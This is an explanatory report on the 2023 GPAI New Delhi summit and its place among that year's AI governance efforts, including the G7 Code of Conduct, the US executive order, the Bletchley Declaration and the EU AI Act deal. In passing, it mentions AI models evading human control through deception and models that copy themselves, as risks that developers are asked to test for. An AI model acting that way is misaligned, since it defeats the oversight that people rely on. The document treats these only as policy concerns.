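# The 2023 GPAI New Delhi Summit among the AI governance initiatives of late 2023

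## GPAI and India before October 2023

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative in which governments and experts work together on practical AI projects. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded it in June 2020. It held its 2023 summit in New Delhi, at the end of a year in which several other groups of governments had produced texts of their own on AI. The main events of that year were these:

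- 20 May 2023: G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, launch the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI.
- 7 September: G7 digital ministers commit to drafting a code of conduct for AI developers.
- 9–10 September: G20 leaders adopt a declaration in New Delhi with a paragraph on AI.
- 26 October: The UN Secretary-General forms a High-level Advisory Body on AI.
- 30 October: The US president signs an executive order on AI, and G7 leaders issue the Code of Conduct.
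- 1 November: At a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
- 8 December: EU negotiators reach a deal on the AI Act.
- 12–14 December: GPAI meets in New Delhi, where its ministers approve the New Delhi Declaration.

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The G20 also includes large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil.

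### What GPAI was

Canada and France proposed the partnership at the 2018 G7 summit. GPAI's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) committed the founders, including India, to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied work. The founders chose four themes for working groups: responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies, would host the secretariat, and two centres, in Montréal and Paris, would support the experts.

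By 2023 GPAI had 29 members, which Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* lists as 28 countries and the EU. Half of the countries were European, and Senegal was the only African one. China was not a member, as a former Indian ambassador pointed out in Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023). China is in the G20 and later joined the Bletchley Declaration, so GPAI was a narrower group than either.

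What the members had in common was the OECD AI Principles. According to DFKI's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, the first countries to adopt them, in 2019, were the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. India was not one of them. The text has five principles for those who build and run AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
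- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five recommendations to governments follow, covering research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, preparing workers, and international cooperation. The principles and recommendations are all general. Under the transparency principle, for example, people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge its output using plain information about the factors behind it, but the text does not name an authority to hear the challenge.

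GPAI's rulebook, the *Terms of Reference* (2022), reproduces the principles word for word in an annex. An applicant that had not adhered to the OECD's recommendation could endorse the annex instead, so countries outside the OECD's circle could apply. Under the rulebook, membership carried no legally binding rights or obligations. GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and implementing the principles, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it would not work on national defence.

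Projects typically began with the experts, who served as individuals for three-year terms. There could be up to six per member, or 174 for a membership of 29. Together they formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group and worked mostly in the four working groups. Each working group proposed projects to a Steering Committee of six government representatives and six experts, with one government seat reserved for an emerging or developing country. The committee put the proposals into an annual work plan. The Executive Council, in which officials from every member met three times a year, approved the plan. The experts then carried out the projects with administrative help from the support centres, and each report had to carry a disclaimer showing whose views it represented.

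The Ministerial Council, the yearly meeting of members' ministers, was GPAI's highest body. It admitted new members, approved the themes for the next year's work and could issue public statements. Members voted on a decision only if one of them objected, and it then needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

Officials described some of the results at a panel in October 2023, and the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum published rough live captions of the discussion (IGF, 2023). One GPAI report argued that anyone who releases a new foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many uses) should also supply a tool for detecting its output. Another project produced a service for helping small firms find suitable AI products, and this service was being tested in Singapore, Germany and Poland. A third project, on intellectual property and contracts, held workshops at the Max Planck Institute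 and Duke University. This work was useful, but governments were not required to adopt any of it.

### Japan, India and the chair

Three GPAI members served as chairs at any time. Each year the Council elected an Incoming Chair, which became Lead Chair the next year and Outgoing Chair the year after that. The Lead Chair ran the Council's meetings, spoke for the members in public and normally hosted the summit. The Incoming Chair's one substantial power was to propose the themes for the experts' work in the following year.

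At the Tokyo summit of November 2022, ministers welcomed India's election as Incoming Chair for 2023 and named Japan as Lead Chair for that year (GPAI, 2022). Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a government page, states that India won more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes and lists its roles as Incoming Chair in 2023, Lead Chair in 2024 and Outgoing Chair in 2025. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who handled GPAI, told the October panel that a Lead Chair hosts its summit on the first day of its term. This explains why the December 2023 summit took place in New Delhi, although Japan had led GPAI throughout the previous year.

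Public statements often blurred the difference between Chair and Incoming Chair. In November 2022, the Indian government announced that India was taking over "the chair" from France, as Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022) reported, but the same announcement listed Japan as Lead Council Chair. The magazine Swarajya wrote that an Indian minister had "assumed the chair for 2023". The White House also called India the Chair of GPAI when it announced the president's executive order on 30 October 2023, although India was still Incoming Chair on that date.

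Japan also held the G7 presidency in 2023. On 20 May (Digital Policy Alert's date), the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima Process, a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). It was to work "in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI". In the same passage of their communiqué, they encouraged the OECD to analyse the effects of policy and encouraged GPAI "to conduct practical projects".

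The ministers kept to that division of labour when they met online on 7 September with the OECD and GPAI as partners. In their statement (G7, 2023), they promised guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and they welcomed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The section on projects lists GPAI, along with the OECD and UNESCO, as a possible partner for work such as better techniques for spotting AI-made disinformation. The G7 governments and the EU therefore kept the drafting of rules for themselves, which was consistent with GPAI's own terms of reference. This left India, which was about to lead GPAI, outside the group drafting the most important new text of the autumn.

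### India's position on regulation

On 5 April 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, told parliament in a written reply that the government was not considering legislating on AI or regulating its growth. In the reply, which Deccan Herald reported, he acknowledged the risks of biased and discriminatory decisions, privacy violations, opaque systems, and uncertainty over who is responsible for harm. His remedies were standards for responsible AI and the promotion of good practice. He also described public investment in computing, including a 200-petaflop pilot system meant for researchers and start-ups.

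The government held back from regulating AI for economic reasons. Vaishnaw expected AI to have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. His reply came a few days after Sridhar Vembu, head of the Indian software company Zoho, had written to the government asking for immediate regulation.

The emphasis changed within two months. On 24 May Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister in the same ministry, said that a planned Digital India Act would include a chapter on AI and other emerging technologies and would regulate them "through the prism of user harm". The Act, still under consultation, was to replace India's two-decade-old information technology law. Chandrasekhar was answering a question about OpenAI, whose leaders had just proposed an international authority for the most powerful AI. Business Standard's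 *DIA to look at guardrails for AI via prism of user harm* (2023) reported that he had no objection to a "United Nations of AI", but said it would not stop India from protecting its own users.

On 9 June he was blunter, saying that AI would either mitigate harm to users or "not be allowed to operate", because toxicity and criminality on the internet had increased significantly (Jose, 2023, *India Will Regulate AI, Says MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar*). He saw no threat to jobs for the next few years, but thought there might be one after five to seven years, according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023).

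It seems fairer to call this change a shift of emphasis than a reversal, within a policy that had never included a dedicated AI statute. The two ministers were discussing somewhat different things, as Vaishnaw ruled out a law to regulate the growth of AI, while Chandrasekhar promised that a general internet law would include a chapter on harm to users. Chandrasekhar had also spoken of guardrails against misuse and user harm as early as November 2022, when India won its GPAI post, as OpenGov Asia reported at the time. Anurag Mehra of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay did see a reversal. In *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that India's position had "swung between extremes" and advised against rushing into a comprehensive law that would soon be out of date. His view has some basis, since nothing in the April reply is as tough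 as the threat to keep harmful systems off the market.

In the New Delhi Leaders' Declaration of September 2023, which India negotiated as that year's G20 president, the G20 leaders agreed to pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach that maximizes the benefits" of AI and "takes into account the risks". They listed a dozen matters that responsible AI must address, among them human rights, transparency, safety, human oversight, data protection and regulation. They also reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which draw on the OECD's, and promised to promote responsible AI for the UN's development goals.

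The slash in "regulatory/governance" lets countries with and without an AI law claim to follow the declaration. This was probably necessary for the United States, the EU, China and Russia to all accept the text. The leaders' promise to work together on international cooperation, and on "further discussions on international governance for AI", was equally easy to keep. A year later, the G20 Research Group's *Digital Economy* (2024) gave 18 of the 20 members, including Russia and China, full marks for complying with that promise.

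### What India wanted from GPAI

Kavita Bhatia presented the Indian government's plans for chairing GPAI at the October 2023 panel. She said that India wanted GPAI to become the point of contact for information, standards and frameworks on AI, much as the World Health Organization (WHO) is for health. India also wanted GPAI to have more members, and more governments to use its existing work. Its other main aim was fairer access to computing power, datasets and software testbeds for countries that lacked these resources for AI research.

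Abhishek Singh, the head of the state-owned Digital India Corporation, argued that a few companies and countries held most AI technology, while low- and middle-income countries stood to gain a great deal from it in fields such as the detection of tuberculosis and cancer. He suggested sharing computing infrastructure and datasets. His model was India's experience with digital public infrastructure, the identity and payment systems that the Indian state runs for hundreds of millions of people. The G20 leaders had just welcomed an Indian plan for a global repository of such systems, and Singh hoped that jointly developed AI tools could go into a similar repository for any country to copy.

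The comparison with the WHO shows how far India's ambition exceeded what GPAI could do. The WHO rests on a treaty and includes nearly every country. GPAI had 29 members and no power to bind them, and its terms of reference steered it away from high-level norms. Ministers could have changed those terms by a two-thirds vote, but India would have had to persuade GPAI's G7 members to give the organization work they were already doing elsewhere. Shared computing and a larger membership were more realistic aims, since neither required GPAI to make rules. There was some demand for membership. At the same panel, a Slovak official said Slovakia was considering joining, and a participant from Peru asked how her country could join. Paic, the head of the secretariat, answered that applications for 2023 had closed.

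The people who ran GPAI worried about its international standing. Iida said that Japan had begun its term by recognising weaknesses from earlier years, above all in communicating GPAI's message to the rest of the world. In response, Japan drafted the first ministers' declaration, for the Tokyo summit, and held more than 20 side events there where experts could present their work. It also proposed a third support centre, in Tokyo, and Iida hoped that closer work with the Hiroshima Process would make GPAI better known. A year after the Tokyo summit, Bhatia wanted more "visibility" for GPAI's outputs, which suggests that the problem remained.

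The officials were more confident about GPAI's influence. Alan Paic said that GPAI had achieved very significant impact, and cited the proposal on detection tools as proof, saying some countries had already included it in their legislation. Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, said its members had presented the idea to the European Parliament and the US Congress. This was the best evidence anyone on the panel gave, but Paic did not name the countries, and a single proposal is a modest result for three years of work by four groups of experts.

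A more immediate problem was that the agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023, the month in which India would take over as chair. Members spent part of 2023 negotiating a replacement but failed to agree on one, according to a later paper from GPAI (2024). They extended the existing agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, which left India to lead the search for a permanent arrangement. That search ended in a merger with the OECD's own work on AI.

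## The UN body, the US order, the G7 code and Bletchley, October to November 2023

While GPAI's members were negotiating over their secretariat, four other initiatives appeared between 26 October and 2 November: the UN Advisory Body, the US executive order, the G7's Code of Conduct and the declaration from Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Only the US order created legal duties for companies.

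### The UN Advisory Body

The UN first proposed an advisory body in 2020. In 2023 it asked the public to nominate experts or themselves, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* gives the planned size as up to 32 experts, but the final list, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names. The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but they served in a personal capacity, so officials on the body did not commit their governments to anything.

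The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted the body to make preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023 on the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways of using it for the UN's development goals. Guterres explained in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity* that the body's work would feed into talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement planned for September 2024. No government or company had to follow the body's recommendations.

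Two members were Indian experts, Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT, and Nazneen Rajani, lead researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and a former Indian diplomat, is on the UN list without a country. Deccan Herald counted him as a third Indian member in *Eminent technology experts from India named to new AI advisory body*. China had two members, and six came from African countries.

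Guterres did not mention GPAI or India at the launch, but he asked the body to consider how to "link various AI governance initiatives that are already under way", a task close to India's ambitions for GPAI. A few weeks earlier, Kavita Bhatia had said that India wanted GPAI to become the world's point of contact on AI. GPAI therefore had a competitor for that role in the UN body, and nearly every country belongs to the UN. Guterres also complained that AI expertise was "concentrated in a handful of companies and countries", and Abhishek Singh had made a similar complaint on the same panel as Bhatia.

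### The US Executive Order

President Biden's order of 30 October, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Its main demand on companies was a reporting duty for developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

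The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring these developers to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protect it from attack
- who owns and holds the finished model's parameters, and how they are kept secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws, and what the company did about them

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

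Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs would take longer because clusters do not reach their theoretical maximum.

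A company that met the reporting duty did not need a licence, and its model did not have to reach any particular safety score before release. The White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), nevertheless promised that the measures would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy" before release. Reports alone could not ensure that, although the government would learn from them which models to worry about. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

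The order could also have affected developers outside the United States. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The provisional threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. The rule would have covered an Indian company that rented American computers for training on that scale.

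The order directed the Secretary of State to work with allies in "bilateral, multilateral, and multi-stakeholder fora" and to encourage them to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. The State Department and the US aid agency had a year to publish a handbook on AI in global development. The order's international sections do not name GPAI or India.

India appears only in the fact sheet. The White House said there that it had consulted India, 19 other countries and the EU on AI governance. The fact sheet also describes the president's actions as supporting and complementing Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process, the British summit, "India's leadership as Chair" of GPAI, and discussions at the UN. This friendly acknowledgement placed GPAI beside better-known efforts, but it gave GPAI no task and required no action from federal agencies.

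### The G7 Code of Conduct

The G7 leaders issued the Code of Conduct on the same day as the US order and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to it. The text, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, is voluntary guidance that companies, universities and public bodies can all endorse. It has eleven actions:

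1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
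6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Where feasible, use watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated content.
8. Give priority to research on reducing risks.
9. Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

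The first action, the most detailed, is for developers to test their systems in secure environments at several stages, using both internal and independent testers. They should look for risks such as help with weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves, as well as bias and disinformation. This overlaps a good deal with the US order. But the Code has no numerical threshold for an "advanced" system, so developers could largely decide for themselves whether it applied to them.

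The Code also did not name anyone to check whether developers kept their promises. The G7 governments committed to proposing monitoring tools "in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and other stakeholders". They presented the Code as something for developers to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and let each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way.

The G7 leaders gave GPAI a second role in their accompanying statement, where they told their ministers to work with GPAI and the OECD to complete a policy framework, including joint projects, by the end of the year. The ministers agreed the framework on 1 December. This was the most definite work that any of the four initiatives gave GPAI, but it was still the supporting role the G7 had assigned it in May.

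The leaders asked ministers to consult governments and others outside the G7, "including developing and emerging economies", but did not mention India. India could now comment on the Hiroshima Process as a member of GPAI or as one of those economies, although the G7 had already finished the Code.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). It defines frontier AI mainly as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", but also includes some narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, through either deliberate misuse or a failure to keep them in line with human intentions. They were especially concerned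 about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries. They said that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but imposed no legal duty on them. The phrase "national circumstances" appears twice in the declaration, once about how countries might classify risks and once about how their policies might differ. India, which had no AI law, could therefore follow the declaration as easily as the EU, which was about to agree on one.

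One passage of the Bletchley declaration closely resembles the G20 declaration that India had negotiated in September. The Bletchley signatories wanted countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" way of governing AI that would make the most of its benefits while allowing for its risks. Apart from "proportionate", this is almost the G20 wording. The list of issues that AI policy must address, from human rights to data protection, is also very similar. The Bletchley declaration does not cite the G20, but the resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, and it may be the clearest Indian influence on the text.

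The signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries "strengthen AI capacity building" and use AI for sustainable growth. The declaration provides no money for this and no plan to share computing power or datasets, which Indian officials had asked for in October. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced a separate £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa.

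The declaration does not name GPAI, but it refers several times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which could include GPAI as well as the G7, the OECD and the UN.

### What India said at Bletchley

Rajeev Chandrasekhar represented India and spoke at the opening session. He argued that governments had learned from social media that "allowing innovation to get ahead of regulation" exposed people to toxicity and misinformation. ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) also reported his call for a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape the future of technology. He was impatient with the phrase "AI for good" and asked whether there was an AI for bad.

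Back in New Delhi on 3 November, he stressed the other side of his argument. He told reporters that India had proposed at the summit that technology should not be "demonised" to the point where governments "regulate it out of existence". At the same briefing, he repeated that innovation must not get ahead of regulation. The two statements are compatible and match the position he had taken since May, but they would have given other governments little idea of how strict India's rules might be.

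On the second day Chandrasekhar took part in two ministerial round tables and invited all countries to the GPAI summit in December. IndiaAI (2023), an Indian government site, reported that he spoke of India "in its capacity as the chair" of GPAI. He also met ministers from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. In the Dutch meeting he called for a consensus on the dos and don'ts of AI "among democratic nations", according to India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023). Such a consensus suited GPAI better than the Bletchley group, which included China. He stressed the harms of deepfakes and disinformation, which he said India's more than 800 million internet users had already experienced.

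Chandrasekhar presented the New Delhi summit as a step from Bletchley towards a worldwide agreement. He said governments would discuss the risks further in December and have a "global framework in place" by the next AI summit, in South Korea in 2024 (The Morung Express' *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*). But the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the Korean event as a "mini virtual summit" within six months, to be followed by a meeting in France, and does not mention agreeing a global framework at either.

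The Chair's Summary gave India some of the recognition it wanted. Britain and other participants praised bodies that do "applied research and practical activities such as GPAI", and welcomed "India's upcoming Chairmanship and hosting of the December Summit". "Upcoming" was correct, unlike the titles the White House and Chandrasekhar had used. The summary also credits the OECD and GPAI with a "vital role" in supplying evidence and policy guidance. However, it was Britain's own account of the discussions, so this praise carried less weight than a mention in the declaration would have. Britain also listed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had put forward in October, among the other initiatives participants had raised.

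### The agreement on safety testing

India's inclusion was limited. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the programme published two weeks beforehand, split the second day into two parallel tracks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would meet "a small group of governments, companies and experts", while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would agree next steps with "international counterparts". Chandrasekhar's round tables appear to have been part of Donelan's track.

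Sunak's meeting produced the more concrete result, a statement on testing new AI models, which the UK Government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists the EU and ten countries: the seven G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. All eleven belonged to GPAI. Ten companies and company divisions also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

In an agreement that was not legally binding, the participants said that developers and governments should assess the risks of frontier models before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outside experts evaluate models developed in their countries. They planned to work towards shared testing methods and to pass results, when safe, to other countries where a model would be used. India might therefore receive test results for American models used there, but it would have no part in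 deciding how the tests worked.

The statement does not explain the choice of countries. British descriptions of the group were general:

- Sunak spoke of "like-minded governments" in his closing speech.
- The UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* refers to "leading AI nations".
- VOA reported that Britain had called it a small group of countries "with shared values", and that China did not take part on the second day.

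None of these phrases is a stated reason for India's absence. Brazil, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye, also GPAI members at Bletchley, were missing from the list too. The participants hoped to add more countries later and to help developing countries build their own testing capacity.

India's omission is still striking, because Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described the agreement as "building on the G7 Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI". India was about to lead GPAI but had not joined the agreement, although every G7 country had.

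### Who belonged to GPAI and who went to Bletchley

GPAI and the Bletchley summit each had 29 participants, counting the EU. Eighteen appear on both the Bletchley list and the one on GPAI's website.

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Both (18) | Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States, EU |
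| GPAI only (11) | Argentina, Belgium, Czech Republic, Denmark, Mexico, New Zealand, Poland, Senegal, Serbia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Bletchley only (11) | Chile, China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |

Seven of the eleven GPAI members that did not attend Bletchley are European. Eleven countries attended Bletchley but were not GPAI members, and nine of them are in Africa, Asia or Latin America, including China, one of the world's leading developers of AI. Three African states attended Bletchley, while GPAI had one African member.

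This weakens any claim by GPAI to speak for the Global South, a loose term for the poorer and emerging countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. On a narrow count, five GPAI members belonged to it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico and Senegal. When GPAI had only its founding members, its *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* was already calling for more countries to take part, "especially countries and entities from the Global South". The 30 members of that working group came from 17 countries, none of them African.

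GPAI covered a much larger share of the Global South by population than by number of countries, because India has about 1.4 billion people. Its developing members also had more formal power than the guests at Bletchley. They could vote on GPAI's decisions and elect its chair, while Britain chaired the Bletchley summit and set its objectives. None of the countries that attended Bletchley but did not belong to GPAI joined the agreement on testing, so they had no part in the main practical result of the second day, despite the wide attendance on the first.

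As chair, India could not speak for the African and Asian governments that were outside GPAI and had not asked it to. It could use its term to argue for cheaper computing and better datasets for poorer countries, and it could try to recruit more of them as members. Recruitment in Africa proved difficult. Senegal was still the only African member in April 2026, when GPAI had grown to 46 members, according to *What is GPAI?*, a page from the Japanese research institute NICT.

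## The EU AI Act deal and the New Delhi Summit, December 2023

In early December, the G7 finished the policy framework of its Hiroshima Process and the EU settled the main terms of its AI Act. The G7 treated GPAI as a partner, but the European Commission did not mention GPAI when it announced the AI Act deal.

### The G7 framework

The framework that G7 digital ministers endorsed online on 1 December has four parts: the OECD's report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, the Code of Conduct, and cooperation on projects. Much of this was already public. The main addition was a version of the principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI. This version repeats the eleven headings of the Code and adds a twelfth, under which people should improve their own and others' digital skills and share information about new risks.

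The ministers called the OECD and GPAI their "knowledge partners". *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists these two as the only organisations invited. The ministers also welcomed generative AI projects at a "forthcoming GPAI Tokyo Center", the third support centre, which Japan had proposed. The projects were to help put the results of the Hiroshima Process into practice.

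GPAI's role in checking whether companies followed the Code became less certain. In October the G7 had promised to consult GPAI on monitoring tools, but the December work plan names only the OECD and "other stakeholders". GPAI could still be one of those stakeholders, but the OECD's role was now clearer.

In a further statement on 6 December, the G7 leaders promised to advance international discussions on AI governance and to help different countries' frameworks work together. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI* summarises the statement.

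### The deal on the EU AI Act

Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the AI Act on 8 December, four days before the New Delhi summit opened. The last trilogue, a negotiation between those two institutions and the Commission, took 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). Parliament and the Council still had to approve the law formally.

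The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* explains how the law sorts AI systems by the risk of their use:

- **Unacceptable risk:** The Act bans these systems. Examples are social scoring, emotion recognition in the workplace, and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things.
- **High risk:** Developers must meet strict requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. This tier includes medical devices and systems for recruiting staff.
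- **Transparency risk:** Users must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must carry a label.
- **Minimal risk:** Spam filters and most other systems have no new obligations.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have separate rules. All are subject to transparency requirements. Developers of very powerful models that could pose "systemic risks" must also manage those risks, monitor serious incidents, evaluate their models and test them against deliberate attacks. The Code of Conduct includes similar measures, but under the Act the EU could fine a company for failing to take them.

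The largest fines, for using banned systems, are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for most other violations could reach €15 million or 3%, and those for supplying incorrect information could reach €7.5 million or 1.5%. The bans were to apply six months after the law entered into force, the rules on general-purpose AI models after twelve months, and most of the rest after two years.

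The Commission expected its new AI Office, which would enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, to become an "international reference point". Kavita Bhatia had wanted a similar role for GPAI in October, but GPAI lacked the legal powers that the AI Office would have. The Commission said it would promote its rules abroad through the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G20 and the UN, but it did not name GPAI, although the EU was a founding member.

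The deal also mattered inside GPAI because twelve of its 28 member countries belonged to the EU and would soon have a common, binding AI law. Any principles that GPAI adopted under India's leadership would have to be compatible with that law and acceptable to members with no AI law.

### India's view of the European approach

Rajeev Chandrasekhar gave India's view two days before the deal, at a technology conference in New Delhi. "Neither the European model nor the American model works for us", he said, according to Nagaland Tribune's *India does not believe in adopting a 'one-size-fits-all model'* (2023). He described the American model as letting the market regulate and the European one as putting citizens' rights first. India wanted a hybrid that would encourage innovation and protect every user.

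This simplified the American position. In a discussion reported by MediaNama (2023), Amlan Mohanty, a scholar at the think tank Carnegie India, more accurately described it as a mix of voluntary commitments and the reporting duties in the president's order. Chandrasekhar also did not say which European rules India would copy and which it would reject. His most specific point was that India was moving from self-regulation to holding online platforms legally accountable for safety and trust.

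But at the same conference he repeated his hope for a common framework before the safety summit in South Korea. Storyboard18's *Rajeev Chandrasekhar, MoS IT, cautions against creating a narrative that demonises AI* (2023) reported that after the EU deal he called for a global framework in place of separate American, European and Indian ones. The EU had just finished negotiating its own detailed law and had little reason to replace it.

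### What was on the summit agenda

The summit ran from 12 to 14 December at the Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The Indian government counted more than 22,000 participants, over 15,000 of them online. In its list of outcomes, reprinted in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), the government claimed that India "brought together all major initiatives for AI", such as the UN Advisory Body and the British summit. The government magazine Informatics repeated the claim a month later in *Advancing Ethical AI Innovations and Global Collaboration for a Secure Technological Future* (2024).

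The printed programme, GPAI's *Agenda* (2023), supports only part of this. It has 26 numbered side events and nine more that GPAI's experts organised. Three of the 26 dealt with other governance initiatives or with regulation in general:

- On Tuesday, a two-hour session by invitation only gave an overview of the results of Bletchley.
- On Wednesday morning, a public session discussed international AI regulation, including whether to regulate each sector separately or to have one law for all of them.
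- On Wednesday evening, members of the UN Advisory Body discussed how existing initiatives "may converge".

On Thursday morning, one of the experts' events was about making "AI multilateralism" work. The programme has no session on the Code of Conduct, the US order or the EU AI Act, although EU negotiators had agreed the Act just the previous weekend. Far more of the programme was about using AI in health, farming, education and public services.

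The speakers covered somewhat more than the titles suggest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, gave the main speech in the session on regulation, where officials from the OECD and the Council of Europe also spoke. A panel on generative AI discussed how the G7's principles might apply. British and Japanese ministers appeared with Chandrasekhar in a conversation on safe AI. India therefore brought together people from several initiatives, though it is a stretch to say that it united the initiatives themselves.

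The timing also limited what these discussions could achieve. The session with the UN Advisory Body was due to start at 18:00 on Wednesday, just as the Ministerial Council was due to finish its work on the declaration, so ministers could not have used anything from the session. The Bletchley session took place a day earlier and could have informed them, but its stated purpose was only to report what had happened in Britain.

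### Modi's call for a global framework

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the summit on 12 December by proposing a global framework for the ethical use of AI, comparable to the agreements countries have on other international issues. His proposal was more ambitious than anything the ministers later agreed to. The framework would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools", according to PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), the English text on the prime minister's website.

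According to the official summary (PMIndia, 2023), Modi added that countries had to finish the framework "within a given time limit" to protect humanity. He warned of deepfakes, cyberattacks, data theft and terrorists getting hold of AI tools. He also asked whether a watermark could identify AI-generated products and whether auditors could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green by capability. That scheme would have differed from the EU's, whose tiers depend mostly on what a system is used for.

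The ministers did not take up the proposal. Their declaration contains no commitment to a global framework, no deadline and no mention of frontier AI. They came closest in a passage supporting the collaborative development of "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms", which any country could satisfy with its own rules. The government's list of outcomes nevertheless includes Modi's call as an achievement of the summit.

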